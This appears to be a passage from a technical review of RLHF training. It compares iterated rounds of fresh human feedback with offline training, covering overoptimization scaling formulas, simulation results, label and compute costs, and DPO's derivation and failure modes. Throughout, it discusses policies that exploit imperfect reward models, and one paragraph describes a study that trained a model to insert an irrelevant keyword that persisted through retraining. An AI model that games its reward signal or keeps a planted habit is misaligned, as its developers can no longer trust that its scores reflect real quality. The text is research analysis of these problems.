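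In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a rough limit on the gain. They model the true quality of responses as normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that a policy at KL divergence $K$ from its starting point can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, or about $1.41\,\sigma d$, where $d = \sqrt{K}$. With $\sigma = 1$ and $d = 10$, the limit is 14.1, and the gain predicted by the iterated formula exceeds it at 29 rounds.

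The formula gives even stranger results if the developer lets $d$ grow. Each round can then run to its own peak at a distance of 4.48 and add 1.79, so the best possible score is proportional to the number of rounds. Four rounds reach 7.2. If the starting policy's scores are normally distributed, fewer than one in a trillion of its responses would score that high, yet 7.2 would be the trained policy's average. Forty rounds would reach 72. These numbers follow from the assumptions that a new reward model is as reliable as the first at any distance and that there is always as much left to improve.

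### The missing number of labels

A more practical objection, for a developer with a fixed budget, is that the formula doesn't include the number of labels. For $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to stay constant, each reward model must be as good as the first. Without reusing old labels, that presumably takes as many new ones in every round, so four rounds would need four times the labels. A developer who instead splits 100,000 labels into four batches gets weaker reward models, at least at first, and Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change with the amount of data.

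Aouad and colleagues measured something close to this. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, applied best-of-$n$ sampling with $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true quality each proxy could deliver before overoptimization set in. This peak grew very slowly, roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the peak were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, a reward model trained on 25,000 comparisons would reach a peak only 6% lower than one trained on 100,000.

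The penalty for splitting a budget may therefore be small, which favours buying labels in rounds. This estimate is rough, because a plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost as well and would double the penalty to 12%. Aouad and colleagues took every response from one fixed model and trained no policies. They did not test collecting labels in response to earlier results, which they leave for future work.

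### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf and colleagues ran iterated RLHF on AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions for such experiments. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and the gold model labelled the pairs. They then trained a new reward model and ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran nearly every set-up with eight random seeds, compared with one run per arm in the experiments with people.

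A developer who retrains in rounds has to decide what to carry over to the next round. The team separately tested carrying over the labels, the reward models and the policy.

The team compared training the reward model on all the labels so far, on only the latest 1,000, and on a sample of 1,000 spread over all rounds, restarting the policy from the reference model in every round. Pooling all the labels worked best, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200, or $d$ between about 7 and 14. But all three options beat a single round. Beyond a divergence of about 200, the first-round policy's gold score dropped below zero, while the fourth-round policies' scores all stayed above zero.

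The option that uses only the latest labels shows the effect of freshness most clearly. Its reward model learned from 1,000 labels in the fourth round, just as in the first, so the improvement must come from which responses the gold model labelled, not from a larger training set. Unfortunately, this was also the only set-up limited to four seeds, because the team ran short of computing power.

The advantage of pooling is harder to interpret. By the fourth round the pooled reward model had been trained on 4,000 labels, but the team did not train one on 4,000 labels from the starting policy alone, which is the comparison a developer with a fixed budget needs. The first round may also be an unusually weak baseline. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. If the same threshold applied here,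 the second round would have helped simply by bringing the total to 2,000. Gao and colleagues suspected that the threshold might be specific to their set-up, so it may not apply here.

A developer can keep the old reward models and combine them instead of pooling labels. The team tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their parameters. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores or parameters did about as well as using the newest model alone, and no combination matched pooled labels. At 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to pooling by the fourth round.

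Restarting the policy from the reference model each round was the safest choice, because it discards any flaws the policy learned along with the rest of the previous round's training. Continuing from the last policy was the worst choice. Those policies overoptimized in the first round and again in the second, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to long optimization, which had made the responses less varied. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy still produces, so a better reward model helps little if the policy keeps giving the same kind of answer.

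They also tried a compromise, starting each round from a weighted average of the parameters of the last policy and the model that policy had started from. Results improved steadily from round to round, especially with the larger reward model, but didn't match those of full restarts. The runs that had overoptimized most badly didn't recover.

With pooled labels and restarts, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed in every round, but the improvements began to level off after about three rounds. Some overoptimization remained in the fourth round under every set-up. It was small in the average scores but clearer when the team compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy had drifted far enough, and this happened fastest in the first round.

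There is little theoretical assurance that further rounds of retraining would fully solve the problem. Wolf and colleagues relate the procedure to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they later have to predict. In this framework, a reward model is stable if optimizing a policy against it and then retraining it on the results produces the same reward model. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to approach a stable reward model at a steady rate only under certain conditions. One is that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's responses only slightly, and PPO generally does not meet this condition.

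### The formula against the simulation

The levelling off is consistent with the formula, even though the formula's score grows forever, because at a fixed distance the formula also gives smaller gains each round. In the invented example, the fourth round adds about 40% as much as the second. Four rounds are too few to distinguish slow logarithmic growth from a true ceiling, particularly when results vary between seeds. The simulation is evidence against the total gain growing in proportion to the number of rounds, which the formula allows if each round runs to its own peak.

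A bigger difficulty is that the formula doesn't describe the procedure that worked best in the simulation. Gao and colleagues assume that each round continues where the last one stopped, so the distances add up. The best procedure instead restarts each round from the reference model and covers the whole distance again, guided by a better reward model. This improves the curve itself, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change between rounds. The gain could be larger or smaller than $\beta d \log k$, and the formula can't be used to determine which.

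Continuing from the last policy failed, although it resembles the formula more closely. It was still not a fair test, because the formula describes short rounds that each cover a fraction of the distance. Wolf and colleagues ran all 6,000 steps in every round, which took many policies past their peak before any fresh labels were collected. In the invented example, a developer who runs the first round to $d = 10$ has already lost more than half of the best score, and no later term in the formula describes recovery from that. A proper test would use short rounds and hold the total distance fixed. Asghari and colleagues report larger gains from more frequent retraining, as the formula suggests, but they did not fit its curve.

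Some of the benefit of retraining in stages may not require new labels. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) stopped training at intervals and refitted the reward model to the same comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy had become more likely to write. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time according to the gold model. This rose to 71.4% with two stages of the new method and 73.6% with three, averaged over three seeds.

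Most of that gain may come from a change to the KL penalty rather than from the retrained reward model. At each stage, Ackermann and colleagues also moved the penalty's anchor, so that it measured drift from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-seed test, moving the anchor while keeping the old reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Researchers who reset the anchor between rounds could therefore attribute to fresh labels a gain that comes from a looser penalty. Wolf and colleagues' restarts avoid this problem because the anchor stays at the reference model throughout.

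The main reason for caution about the size of the effect is that the models were small. Wolf and colleagues point out that the policy's size made little difference to the shape of the curve in Gao and colleagues' work, but that finding is based on two policy sizes and a single round. The size of the reward model matters more. Since $\beta$ falls as reward models grow, and the gain from extra rounds is $\beta d \log k$, retraining at a given distance should help less with a reward model of many billions of parameters than with one of 70 million. However, a better reward model also makes it worthwhile to train further, and the larger $d$ raises the gain again.

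When returns level off probably also depends on the error being corrected. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to insert an irrelevant keyword into its better answers, then ran five rounds of retraining with pooled labels and restarts. The habit grew as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. Retraining largely suppressed it only in the fifth round, when answer quality also improved more slowly.

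## What a round of fresh feedback costs

In a simulation, a gold reward model can label a new round of responses in minutes. A developer who relies on people has to hire and train them, connect them to the latest model, check their answers and wait for the results. Sampling from the policy during training also takes computing time, whether or not anyone labels the samples.

The table shows when each cost arises. Freezing the reward model avoids the repeated labelling costs but not the cost of sampling.

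| Cost | Fully offline | Fresh samples, frozen reward model | Iterated RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Once, or never with a public dataset | Once | Every round |
| Labeller training and quality control | Once | Once | At the start, with checks every round |
| Waiting for labels | Once | Once | Every round |
| Serving the model to labellers | Once | Once | Every round, with a new model |
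| Training the reward model | Once, or never | Once | Every round |
| Sampling during policy training | Never | Throughout | Throughout every round |

### The price of a label

The price depends mostly on how much the labeller has to read and know. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers paid about eight cents a label to have people check TikTok comments for hate speech. Comparing two chatbot answers takes longer. CostBench's *All Surge AI Plans & Pricing*, a third-party price list and so only a rough guide, gives $1.50 per comparison as the self-service rate at the labelling company Surge AI in April 2026. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate $1.30, which they get by dividing the crowdworker bill for an earlier project by the number of samples. A small trained team can work for less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a cost of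 $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with fewer than 20 annotators who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each. (An AI judge costs a cent or two.)

Experts cost far more. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the median advertised rate for mathematics and science work open to US residents was $90 an hour on December 4, 2026. In law, medicine and finance, the median ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports advertised rates of $170 an hour for some physicists and $400 for attorneys.

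The developer also pays the vendor's share. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI companies, pays its contractors 60 to 70% of its revenue, according to the research firm Sacra. If contractors receive two thirds, an expert who earns $90 an hour costs the developer $135. A five-minute comparison then costs about $11, and a three-hour task about $405. Long tasks are common in expert work. In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) describes a Mercor project in which hundreds of people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed marking criteria. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

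Quality control adds to these prices. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), when OpenAI hired labellers for InstructGPT, it screened out most candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Even after screening, the choice of whose labels to keep can change the data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This is a particular problem for a developer who buys labels in rounds. If the workforce changes between rounds, the labels may shift for reasons unrelated to the policy, and a reward model trained on all the rounds will learn from a mixture of standards.

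### The weeks between rounds

Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000 over six weeks. The developer usually has to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones, because the two sides are still working out the instructions. For high-demand fields such as mathematics and coding, the developer has to book the work weeks ahead. A developer who realizes it would be better to label the next model's responses can't always postpone, because the vendor has already assigned its workers elsewhere.

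Labelling can be quick if enough people work on it. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowdworkers finished each study of about 2,000 short examples within two days, whereas students took several weeks. But *Skywork-Reward-V2* had a small team that produced only 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that rate, 100,000 labels would take 33 to 50 weeks.

Before each new round, the developer has to put the latest model online for the labellers. The computing is cheap, at least with a small model. Banerjee and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to generate more than 105,000 short conversations, each ending in two candidate replies, for about $16 at commercial prices. It is harder to have a model whose responses are worth labelling ready by the date in the contract. Lambert says inexperienced teams can reach the final weeks without a clearly improved model,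 and then have to keep buying comparisons of responses from models they don't trust.

Retraining the reward model also takes fairly little compute. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 100,000 comparisons of 2,000 tokens each therefore takes about $10^{19}$ operations. A single modern AI chip running at $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would finish in about seven hours. Retraining the policy takes much more compute, mainly because of sampling.

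### Computing for fresh samples

In offline training the responses already exist, and the hardware can process all the tokens in a response at once. A policy that generates its own responses has to do so one token at a time. Each update changes the policy slightly, so it has to generate new responses before the next update.

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite measurements in which sampling took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time of each training step. Their own figures were 49% on ordinary workloads and 58% on ones with longer reasoning. In *TAILROLL* (2026), with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, sampling took 1,946 seconds of a 3,135-second step, or 62%. When sampling takes 70% of a step, the step takes 3.3 times as long as it would with responses already available.

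These measurements come from models that write long chains of reasoning. Preference training for an ordinary chat assistant is probably nearer the 49% figure, because its responses are shorter. Long responses also cause delays, because a training step often can't finish until the slowest response is complete. The method in *TAILROLL* cut the time per step by 22% by reducing this delay. Developers can also reduce computation by refreshing the samples less often, a compromise called semi-online training.

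Freezing the reward model doesn't reduce this cost, and iterated RLHF multiplies it. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the safest procedure restarted the policy from the reference model each round, so four rounds needed four full training runs.

### Why preference labels age

The winning response in a comparison may still be a poor answer. Suppose a model often invents facts. Labellers will mostly choose the response with fewer invented facts, and the reward model will learn to penalize them. After training, the new model rarely invents facts but adds so many caveats that its answers are hard to find. The old labels are still correct, but few of them involve a choice between a direct answer and an evasive one, so they provide little information about the new model's main fault.

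According to Lambert, each model's responses have their own patterns, and preference data works best when it comes from a model closely related to the one being trained. But he says the need for such data "is not well documented". Much of the evidence for it comes from company reports, such as the one on Llama 2, which don't isolate the effect of fresh labels.

The success of pooled labels in Wolf and colleagues' simulation suggests that old labels keep some value. Prompts and human-written answers last longer, because a developer can give the same prompts to a new model, and the answers used for supervised fine-tuning don't depend on what the current model writes. Comparisons lose value as the model changes, so a team that buys them before its training software is ready may waste much of the money.

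### What groups without labellers use

Many academic groups and small companies can't run a labelling operation, so they reuse public datasets, which are always offline data for them. For example, the dataset that Anthropic released in 2022 has about 161,000 training comparisons, according to *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026). The labels from Anthropic's weekly rounds were fresh for its own model when it collected them, but a group that downloads them in 2026 gets four-year-old judgements about another company's model.

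Newer human data is scarce. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data, which may be part of the reason. The largest recent human datasets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still lists Anthropic's dataset among the best known, along with UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. New releases tend to be narrow. For example, *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) releases 6,390 comparisons of websites built by AI agents, with votes from the users who requested them.

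Researchers therefore combine existing datasets. The reward model in *RightDiff* (2026) uses about 109,000 pairs from four public sources, including HelpSteer3. But more data doesn't necessarily produce a better model. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on several public human datasets and measured how often an AI judge preferred their answers to reference answers. The models improved steadily as they trained on more HelpSteer3 comparisons. All three scored lower than before training when they used a much larger dataset that infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. Comments may get votes because they are funny or simply visible, and they don't read like an assistant's answers.

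A company can also build preference pairs from its own records. In *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, Wang and Ge (2026) trained a model to answer hotel reviews and chose offline training because direct human feedback is costly. They treated managers' real replies as the preferred responses and had GPT-4 write worse ones. This is cheap, but no customer compared the two, so the pairs reflect the researchers' assumptions about what makes a reply worse.

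### Agents

Sampling is most expensive when the model works as an agent, because one sample may be a long run with many paid tool calls. Depending on the agent, fees for 300 web tasks in *WebArena-Pro* (2026) ranged from $166 to about $800, or roughly $0.55 to $2.70 per task. These fees were for testing a finished agent, and training takes many more runs. *LiteResearcher* (2026) reports 73.2 million searches and page requests in a single reinforcement learning run. Commercial services would have charged between $59,000 and $243,000 for them.

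The team avoided these fees by answering the requests from a local collection of web pages. *MM-DeepResearch* (2026) uses a similar offline search engine for the same reason. The samples are still fresh, since the current policy produces them, but the agent practises on a smaller, fixed version of the web. Sampling also still takes computing time. In *ROSE* (2026), it took over 70% of training time for agents, partly because other runs had to wait for a few very long ones.

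Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, avoided sampling during training altogether. Their 8-billion-parameter agent answers difficult questions by searching the web. They had proprietary models research these kinds of questions on the live web, then trained their own model to imitate 33,000 of the successful runs. This model attempted each task several times, and an AI judge scored the attempts. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave about 21,000 preference pairs after filtering, and the team used these to train the model with DPO.

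To find out what online training would have cost, they also ran 50 steps of reinforcement learning. The searches cost about $350, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs, for a total of 1,070 to 1,600 GPU-hours. Even at a dollar per GPU-hour, the hardware would cost at least three times as much as the searches.

The paper gives OffSeeker's search cost as zero, but this covers only training, and building the dataset also required searches. The team's questions took an average of 11.2 tool calls each, so 33,000 runs would involve about 370,000 calls. If all of them were searches at the team's price of $1 per thousand, they would cost about $370, slightly more than the online test. But other groups can reuse the dataset without paying for those searches again.

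The paper's scores, in percent, allow a comparison with agents trained online:

| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp (Chinese) | BrowseComp (English) | Humanity's Last Exam | XBench | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker, 8B, imitation only | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| OffSeeker, 8B, with DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
| WebExplorer, 8B, online | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
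| WebSailor-v2, 30B, before online training | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 | – | – |
| WebSailor-v2, 30B, after online training | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 | – | – |

OffSeeker beats WebExplorer, an online-trained agent of the same size, on three of the six tests and loses on the other three. It also narrowly beats WebSailor, an older 32-billion-parameter agent, on the Chinese browsing test. Offline training can therefore produce a competitive small agent.

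The table also suggests how much improvement offline training may miss. Online training added 7 to 16 points to WebSailor-v2's scores, while DPO added only 1 to 4 points to OffSeeker's. The two agents differ in size and data, so this isn't a fair test. Another online-trained agent in the paper, DeepDive, gained 3 points at most. Zhou and colleagues did not train OffSeeker online and offline at equal cost, which would have been the most useful comparison. Most of OffSeeker's ability comes from imitating stronger models, which isn't possible for a developer whose own model is already the strongest. Its training data also mainly covers web search.

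### When live trials are not an option

Some developers could afford live feedback but can't safely or lawfully collect it. A hospital, for example, can't let a half-trained model advise patients to see which advice works better. But it can sample responses privately and ask doctors to compare them, which provides fresh samples and fresh labels without involving patients. An agent that moves money or controls machinery is harder to train because just running it may cause damage. Without a good simulator, its developer can't safely collect even fresh samples.

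Privacy mainly limits the collection of labels, because someone has to read users' conversations to label them. Real conversations are useful because they show what users currently ask and how the latest model responds. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats can contain sensitive personal information. European data protection law requires a legal basis for using personal data and sets stricter conditions for health data. A company may therefore be unable to send a vendor new conversations every week.

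One possible solution is to create artificial preference data from the private originals, as in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the published result would be almost the same without any one person's data. The guarantee weakens with each additional release based on the same people's data, which is another reason to collect feedback once instead of in rounds.

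### One purchase against eight rounds: an illustrative calculation

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 ordinary labels at $1.50 each. The other figures in this example are invented. Setting up the contract and training the labellers takes four weeks and costs $30,000. The labellers then complete 12,500 comparisons a week. In each round, serving the model and checking the labels costs $5,000, and training the reward model and the policy takes one week and costs another $10,000.

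If the developer buys all the labels at once, it spends $195,000 and finishes in 13 weeks: four for set-up, eight for labelling and one for training. Splitting the purchase into eight rounds of 12,500 labels extends the work to 20 weeks, or to 27 if the vendor needs a week to restart before each later round. The bill rises to $300,000 for the same number of labels.

| Assumptions | One purchase | Eight rounds | Increase |
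|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels, $10,000 per training run | $195,000 | $300,000 | 54% |
| Expert labels at $11, $10,000 per training run | $1,145,000 | $1,250,000 | 9% |
| Ordinary labels, $100,000 per training run | $285,000 | $1,020,000 | 258% |

The developer pays for the labels however many rounds there are, so when labels are expensive, extra rounds add relatively little to the total cost. Extra rounds add a larger share when training runs are expensive, so frequent rounds cost developers of agents the most.

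The developer can recover the lost time by keeping the labellers at work while the next policy trains. In this example, eight rounds would then take 13 weeks, the same as one purchase. But the first two batches would both cover the starting model, and every later batch would cover a policy one round older than under the slower schedule. If a training run failed, the labellers would have to continue with an even older model or wait, possibly at the developer's expense.

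## Training on a fixed dataset: DPO since 2023, its overoptimization and the remedies

A developer who buys all the labels at once avoids the cost of repeated labelling rounds, but ordinary RLHF still requires a reward model and constant sampling from the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which needs neither. It trains the policy on the labelled pairs with a single loss, much like supervised fine-tuning. The drawback is that nobody sees what the policy writes during training.

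### From the KL-penalized objective to one loss

DPO starts from RLHF's KL-penalized objective. For a single prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$, the quantity to maximize is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

This problem has an exact solution. Take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

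$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all responses. With $\beta=0.1$, if one response scores 0.2 points higher than another, its exponential factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as large.

To check that no other policy does better, solve the last equation for the reward:

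$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi_r$.

The solution is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both scores, so it cancels. Write $z$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, with $z_w$ for the preferred response and $z_l$ for the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues put $\beta\log z$ in place of the score in the ordinary reward-model loss:

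$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log z_w-\beta\log z_l\big)\big]$$

The substituted score is called the implicit reward, and the difference inside the brackets is the margin. If the policy doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the margin becomes $0.1\times\log 4=0.14$, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step depends on how wrong the implicit reward is. A pair that it misranks by two points has a weight of 0.88, and a pair that it ranks correctly by two points has 0.12. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

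### What DPO leaves out, and why it spread

DPO keeps the supervised fine-tuning and preference labels from the three-step pipeline but drops the separate reward model, the sampling and the reinforcement learning. It also drops the value function, an extra model that PPO uses to predict rewards and that developers train with the help of the reward model (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). The KL penalty remains only inside the loss, which compares the model being trained with the reference model.

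The derivation also assumes that the labelled responses came from the reference model, but those in public datasets usually didn't. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the model on the preferred responses, so that the reference model more closely resembles the source of the data.

In the original DPO experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. For Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, and people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. DPO achieved these summarization results with little tuning of $\beta$.

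DPO would have become popular even if it had only matched RLHF's quality, because it is easier to use. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with much simpler code and more stable training, and *Suan* (2026) describes it as significantly cheaper than RLHF. PPO needs careful tuning and a lot of computing, so many groups that work with open models could not use it.

Researchers soon proposed variants that keep the margin, $m$, but change the function applied to it:

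| Method | Loss for a pair with margin $m$ | Effect of a growing margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(m)$ | The loss keeps falling |
| Identity preference optimization (IPO) | $(m-1)^2$ | The loss falls until $m=1$, then rises |
| Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | The loss falls until $m=1$, then stays at zero |

When every label for a pair agrees, DPO always rewards a larger margin, so training can push the probability of the rejected response towards zero. IPO's target prevents the margin from growing without limit.

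### The response that nobody judged

All three losses depend on how likely the preferred response is relative to the rejected one, but not on the combined probability of the two.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the only label marks A as better than B. The reference probabilities cancel, so the loss is $\log\big(1+(\pi(B)/\pi(A))^{0.1}\big)$.

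| Policy | A | B | C | A relative to B | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.69 |
| A-heavy | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.56 |
| C-heavy | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 100 | 0.49 |

The C-heavy policy has the lowest loss, although it gives the preferred response only 1% of the time. No labeller has judged C, so it could be excellent or gibberish.

The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it limits drift only relative to an invented reward. The C-heavy policy's implicit reward is 0.46 points higher for C than for A, and the policy is exactly the best trade-off between that reward and drift.

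A developer who looks only at the loss would think training was going well. If they also tracked the probability of A, they would see it fall but would not know what had replaced it. They would have to sample from the policy to find C, and then judge C to learn whether it is any good. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly notes that online variants of DPO can expose ranking failures that are harder to see in fixed comparisons.

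A separate reward model's score for C is also a guess. But in RLHF the policy would start to produce C during training, so the KL penalty would apply to C directly, and anyone who read a few samples would notice it.

The loss allows the C-heavy policy, but training doesn't have to lead there. If each response had its own adjustable parameter, training would raise A's parameter, lower B's and leave C's unchanged, and most of the probability would go to A. But a language model uses the same parameters for every response, so an update on A and B also changes the probability of C.

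*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* includes a test of this with a small recurrent network that makes a series of choices among three options. The researchers fine-tuned the network on a preferred sequence, then trained it on a single comparison between that sequence and another. DPO, IPO and SLiC all made both sequences less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

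### How early the decline begins

The DPO paper reported a slight drop in quality late in one run and left open whether it was overoptimization. The 2024 study of scaling laws answered this question with a much larger set of runs. The researchers trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries to those in the dataset.

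With all three losses, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Models trained with the weaker penalties peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Training on the remaining three quarters of the labels, which the developer would already have paid for, made them worse.

The smallest model drifted furthest and began to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO kept the divergence lower than the other losses did, and with the 6.9-billion-parameter model it showed little or no overoptimization. Overoptimization persisted after correcting for length, so longer summaries alone did not explain it.

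The hump resembles the one that Gao and colleagues measured for PPO. Their formula fitted better than a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the distance $d$ fitted about as well, so the shared shape is weak evidence that the causes are the same.

Measures that don't require sampling are poor guides to where the peak is, which makes it hard for a developer to stop training there. For a model of a given size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs had much relation to the quality of its summaries. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) later found that stopping DPO at the lowest loss on held-out pairs also selected a worse version than the best available. To find the peak, a developer has to generate responses at several points in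 training and have a person or an AI judge compare them. This needs far fewer judgements than a new round of training labels, but it means that even offline training requires some fresh feedback.

The Pythia models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the improvement with size suggests that larger models may degrade less. But with every base model they tried, Barla and colleagues saw DPO's win rate rise for a few passes through the data and then drop significantly. The decline came later than in the Pythia runs, so its timing depends heavily on the model and training settings.

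### Why preferred responses become less likely

DPO often makes the preferred responses in its training data less likely, even though its gradient includes a term that raises their probability. This has several causes, not all of which are harmful.

The loss falls whenever the rejected response loses proportionally more probability than the preferred one. In the C-heavy policy, A has fallen to 3% of its original probability and B to 0.03%. Preferred and rejected responses often share most of their words, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's.

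A second reason has to do with the starting point. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before they apply DPO. Those responses then look roughly like samples from the reference model, and for such samples

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 0$$

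No policy can give a model's own samples a higher average log-probability than that model does. Any movement away from the reference model therefore lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses, even when it improves the policy. In the Pythia experiments, quality rose at first as this average fell, and declined only later.

Nguyen and colleagues identify a third reason, which is harmful. Near the starting point, the DPO loss behaves like the sum of a term that increases the margin and a term, proportional to the square of the margin, that restrains the policy. If the responses came from the current policy, the restraining term would push in the same direction as a KL penalty. With responses from the reference model, it does so only while the policy is close to that model. As the policy moves away, the restraining term starts to lower the probability of both responses in each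 pair, which shifts probability to responses outside the data. This effect grows with distance from the reference model, where restraint is most needed.

A fall in these probabilities is therefore a poor warning sign by itself, because the policy may have shifted toward better answers or toward something like C.

### Adding an imitation term

Fresh samples would show where the probability has gone, but several groups have tried to prevent the problem using only the old data. Most of their methods use some form of pessimism, treating a response as worse than it looks when the data provide little evidence about it.

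The simplest remedy is to keep training the policy to imitate the preferred responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, add the supervised fine-tuning loss to DPO's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the strength of the imitation. In the three-response example, with a combined weight $\eta\beta$ of 0.1, the loss of the A-heavy policy rises only from 0.56 to 0.57, because A is already likely. The loss of the C-heavy policy rises from 0.49 to 0.95. The added term makes the total probability of A matter, which changing $\beta$ alone can't do.

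Other researchers had already used this combination before Liu and colleagues gave it a theoretical basis. They imagine an opponent who chooses a reward model to give the policy a low score relative to a baseline, but who is penalized for contradicting the labels. A policy that does well against this opponent can't depend on high scores that the data don't support. Under certain conditions, the problem reduces to DPO plus imitation of the baseline. Using the preferred responses as the baseline gives the formula above.

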